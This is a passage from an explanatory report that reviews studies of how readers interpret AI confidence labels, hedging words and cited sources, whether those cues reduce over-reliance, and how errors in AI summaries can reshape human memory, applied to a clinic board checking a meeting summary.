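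Studies of question answering give some support for showing sources. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents an interface that pairs each claim with its evidence, reviews earlier experiments. In one, explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, while sources they could check reduced reliance on wrong ones. In another, withholding direct answers reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them decide when to trust the model.

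Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, who wanted excerpts attached to particular claims because links alone took too much effort to check. In a survey of 1,000 American users, reviewing the sources a chatbot provided was one of the most common ways to check an answer, while asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common.

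### What readers think the words mean

A hedge or label can guide readers only if they understand it as the writer intended. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on how people and models express doubt, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A board might therefore read "the clinic is possibly short of money" as a stronger warning than "the delay is possibly due to the weather", even if the writer meant the same probability.

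People interpret other words more consistently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects values from older studies, in which "likely" averages about 70%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) identifies five terms that people interpret consistently enough for a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". "Possible" is a surprising choice, given its wide range. A printed definition would still help.

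Readers also disagree about what a confidence label refers to. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already "double-checked" the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

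The last interpretation is the most dangerous for a summary, because a model can label a claim "high" without checking anything. Printing each label's measured accuracy beside it would make this mistake less likely.

### Whether readers' trust follows the model's confidence

Without labels, readers are poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. For ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own confidence, which the readers couldn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. The researchers calculated it from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, not from confidence the models stated.

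Longer explanations made people trust the answers more but didn't help them spot errors. In a second experiment, explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People were better at judging which answers were right in those cases.

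Their own answers to the questions did not improve. Most people had no specialist knowledge, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer may be wrong is little help to someone who can't find a better one. The clinic's board is better able to check because it has the note and can call the staff.

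Labels have had smaller effects in a more ordinary setting. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one exchange with a chatbot about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, averaging 3.77 with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. Average ratings for right and wrong answers differed by about as little, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day.

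After the researchers revealed which answers were wrong, trust fell furthest when the chatbot had shown high confidence. But the participants only gave opinions about a screenshot, with no decision to make and nothing to check, so the experiment can't show whether labels would change what a careful reader does.

### Guiding attention or giving false reassurance

The argument for labels is that they direct readers' limited time to the claims most likely to be wrong. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said a chatbot's confidence would show "how much research I should put in myself". The objection is that readers will stop checking the other claims.

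*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested what people do when they can check an AI's answers. The study gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web.

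| | No scores | A score for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a link | 56% of answers | 32% |
| Searched the web | 34% | 25% |
| Final answer correct | 66% | 65% |

Showing a score for each step clearly reduced checking, mostly of right answers. People who saw the scores searched the web for only 16% of the right answers but 34% of the wrong ones, the same rate as the group without scores had across all answers. Their final answers were about as accurate as that group's, but they didn't finish significantly faster, and they still accepted about half of the wrong answers. The display also set out arguments for and against each answer, which may have had more influence than the scores.

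The shaded words gave a worse result. People who saw them agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% without scores, and their accuracy did not improve. Some called the shading an "attention guide", but people may have agreed more because they put more trust in the unshaded words.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The clinic's table of claims has a similar weakness, because a June claim wrongly tagged as "stated" would appear there without a confidence label. A line above the table should say that nobody has checked the unlabeled claims.

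In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and Zhuang (2026) compared plain confidence cues with a system that ranks the uncertain passages, gives context for judging each one and suggests what to do about it. The 18 participants checked more efficiently and divided their effort better with the system. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a short list of claims to check, with the source passages attached, would help the board more than labels scattered through the text.

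### Relying on a human reviewer

Sending a claim to a person for checking works only if that person can recognize an error in it. Even someone who attended a meeting may miss errors in a summary of it, because reading the summary can change what they remember.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested this with an animated film of a car that turns at an intersection and hits a pedestrian. Half a century of research has shown that misleading information after an event can alter people's memory of it, and the researchers wanted to know whether an AI summary has the same effect. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the procedure:

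1. Participants watched one of two versions of the film, which differed mainly in whether the intersection had a stop sign or a yield sign.
2. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that gave either the correct sign or the other one.
3. They then answered 12 questions about the film, each with two options, including one about the sign.

Among the 328 participants analyzed, those who had read an accurate summary chose the correct sign 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Participants hadn't forgotten the whole film, since 96.6% correctly remembered whether it was day or night.

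Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that participants were equally accurate whether they believed an AI or a person had written the summary. Their trust in AI and familiarity with it also made no difference. A general notice that "AI wrote this summary" may therefore do little to protect a reviewer. The experiment didn't test a warning about a particular claim, such as a "low" label beside the mention of the sign.

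The researchers inserted the wrong sign into AI-written summaries, so 44.8% measures the effect of one planted error, not of ordinary AI summaries. The error also concerned a brief visual detail, and people may better remember the main point of a meeting they took part in.

A reviewer can reduce the risk by working from the source instead of memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate account of a police incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident. Looking for errors in the report, or watching the body-camera footage, largely prevented this. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, a conference abstract by the same team,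 describes the protection as partial.

A reviewer checking a summary of a board meeting should compare each doubtful claim with the recording or with notes that predate the summary. This takes longer than asking someone whether the summary looks right, and the clinic should include the extra time in its estimate of how long a check takes.
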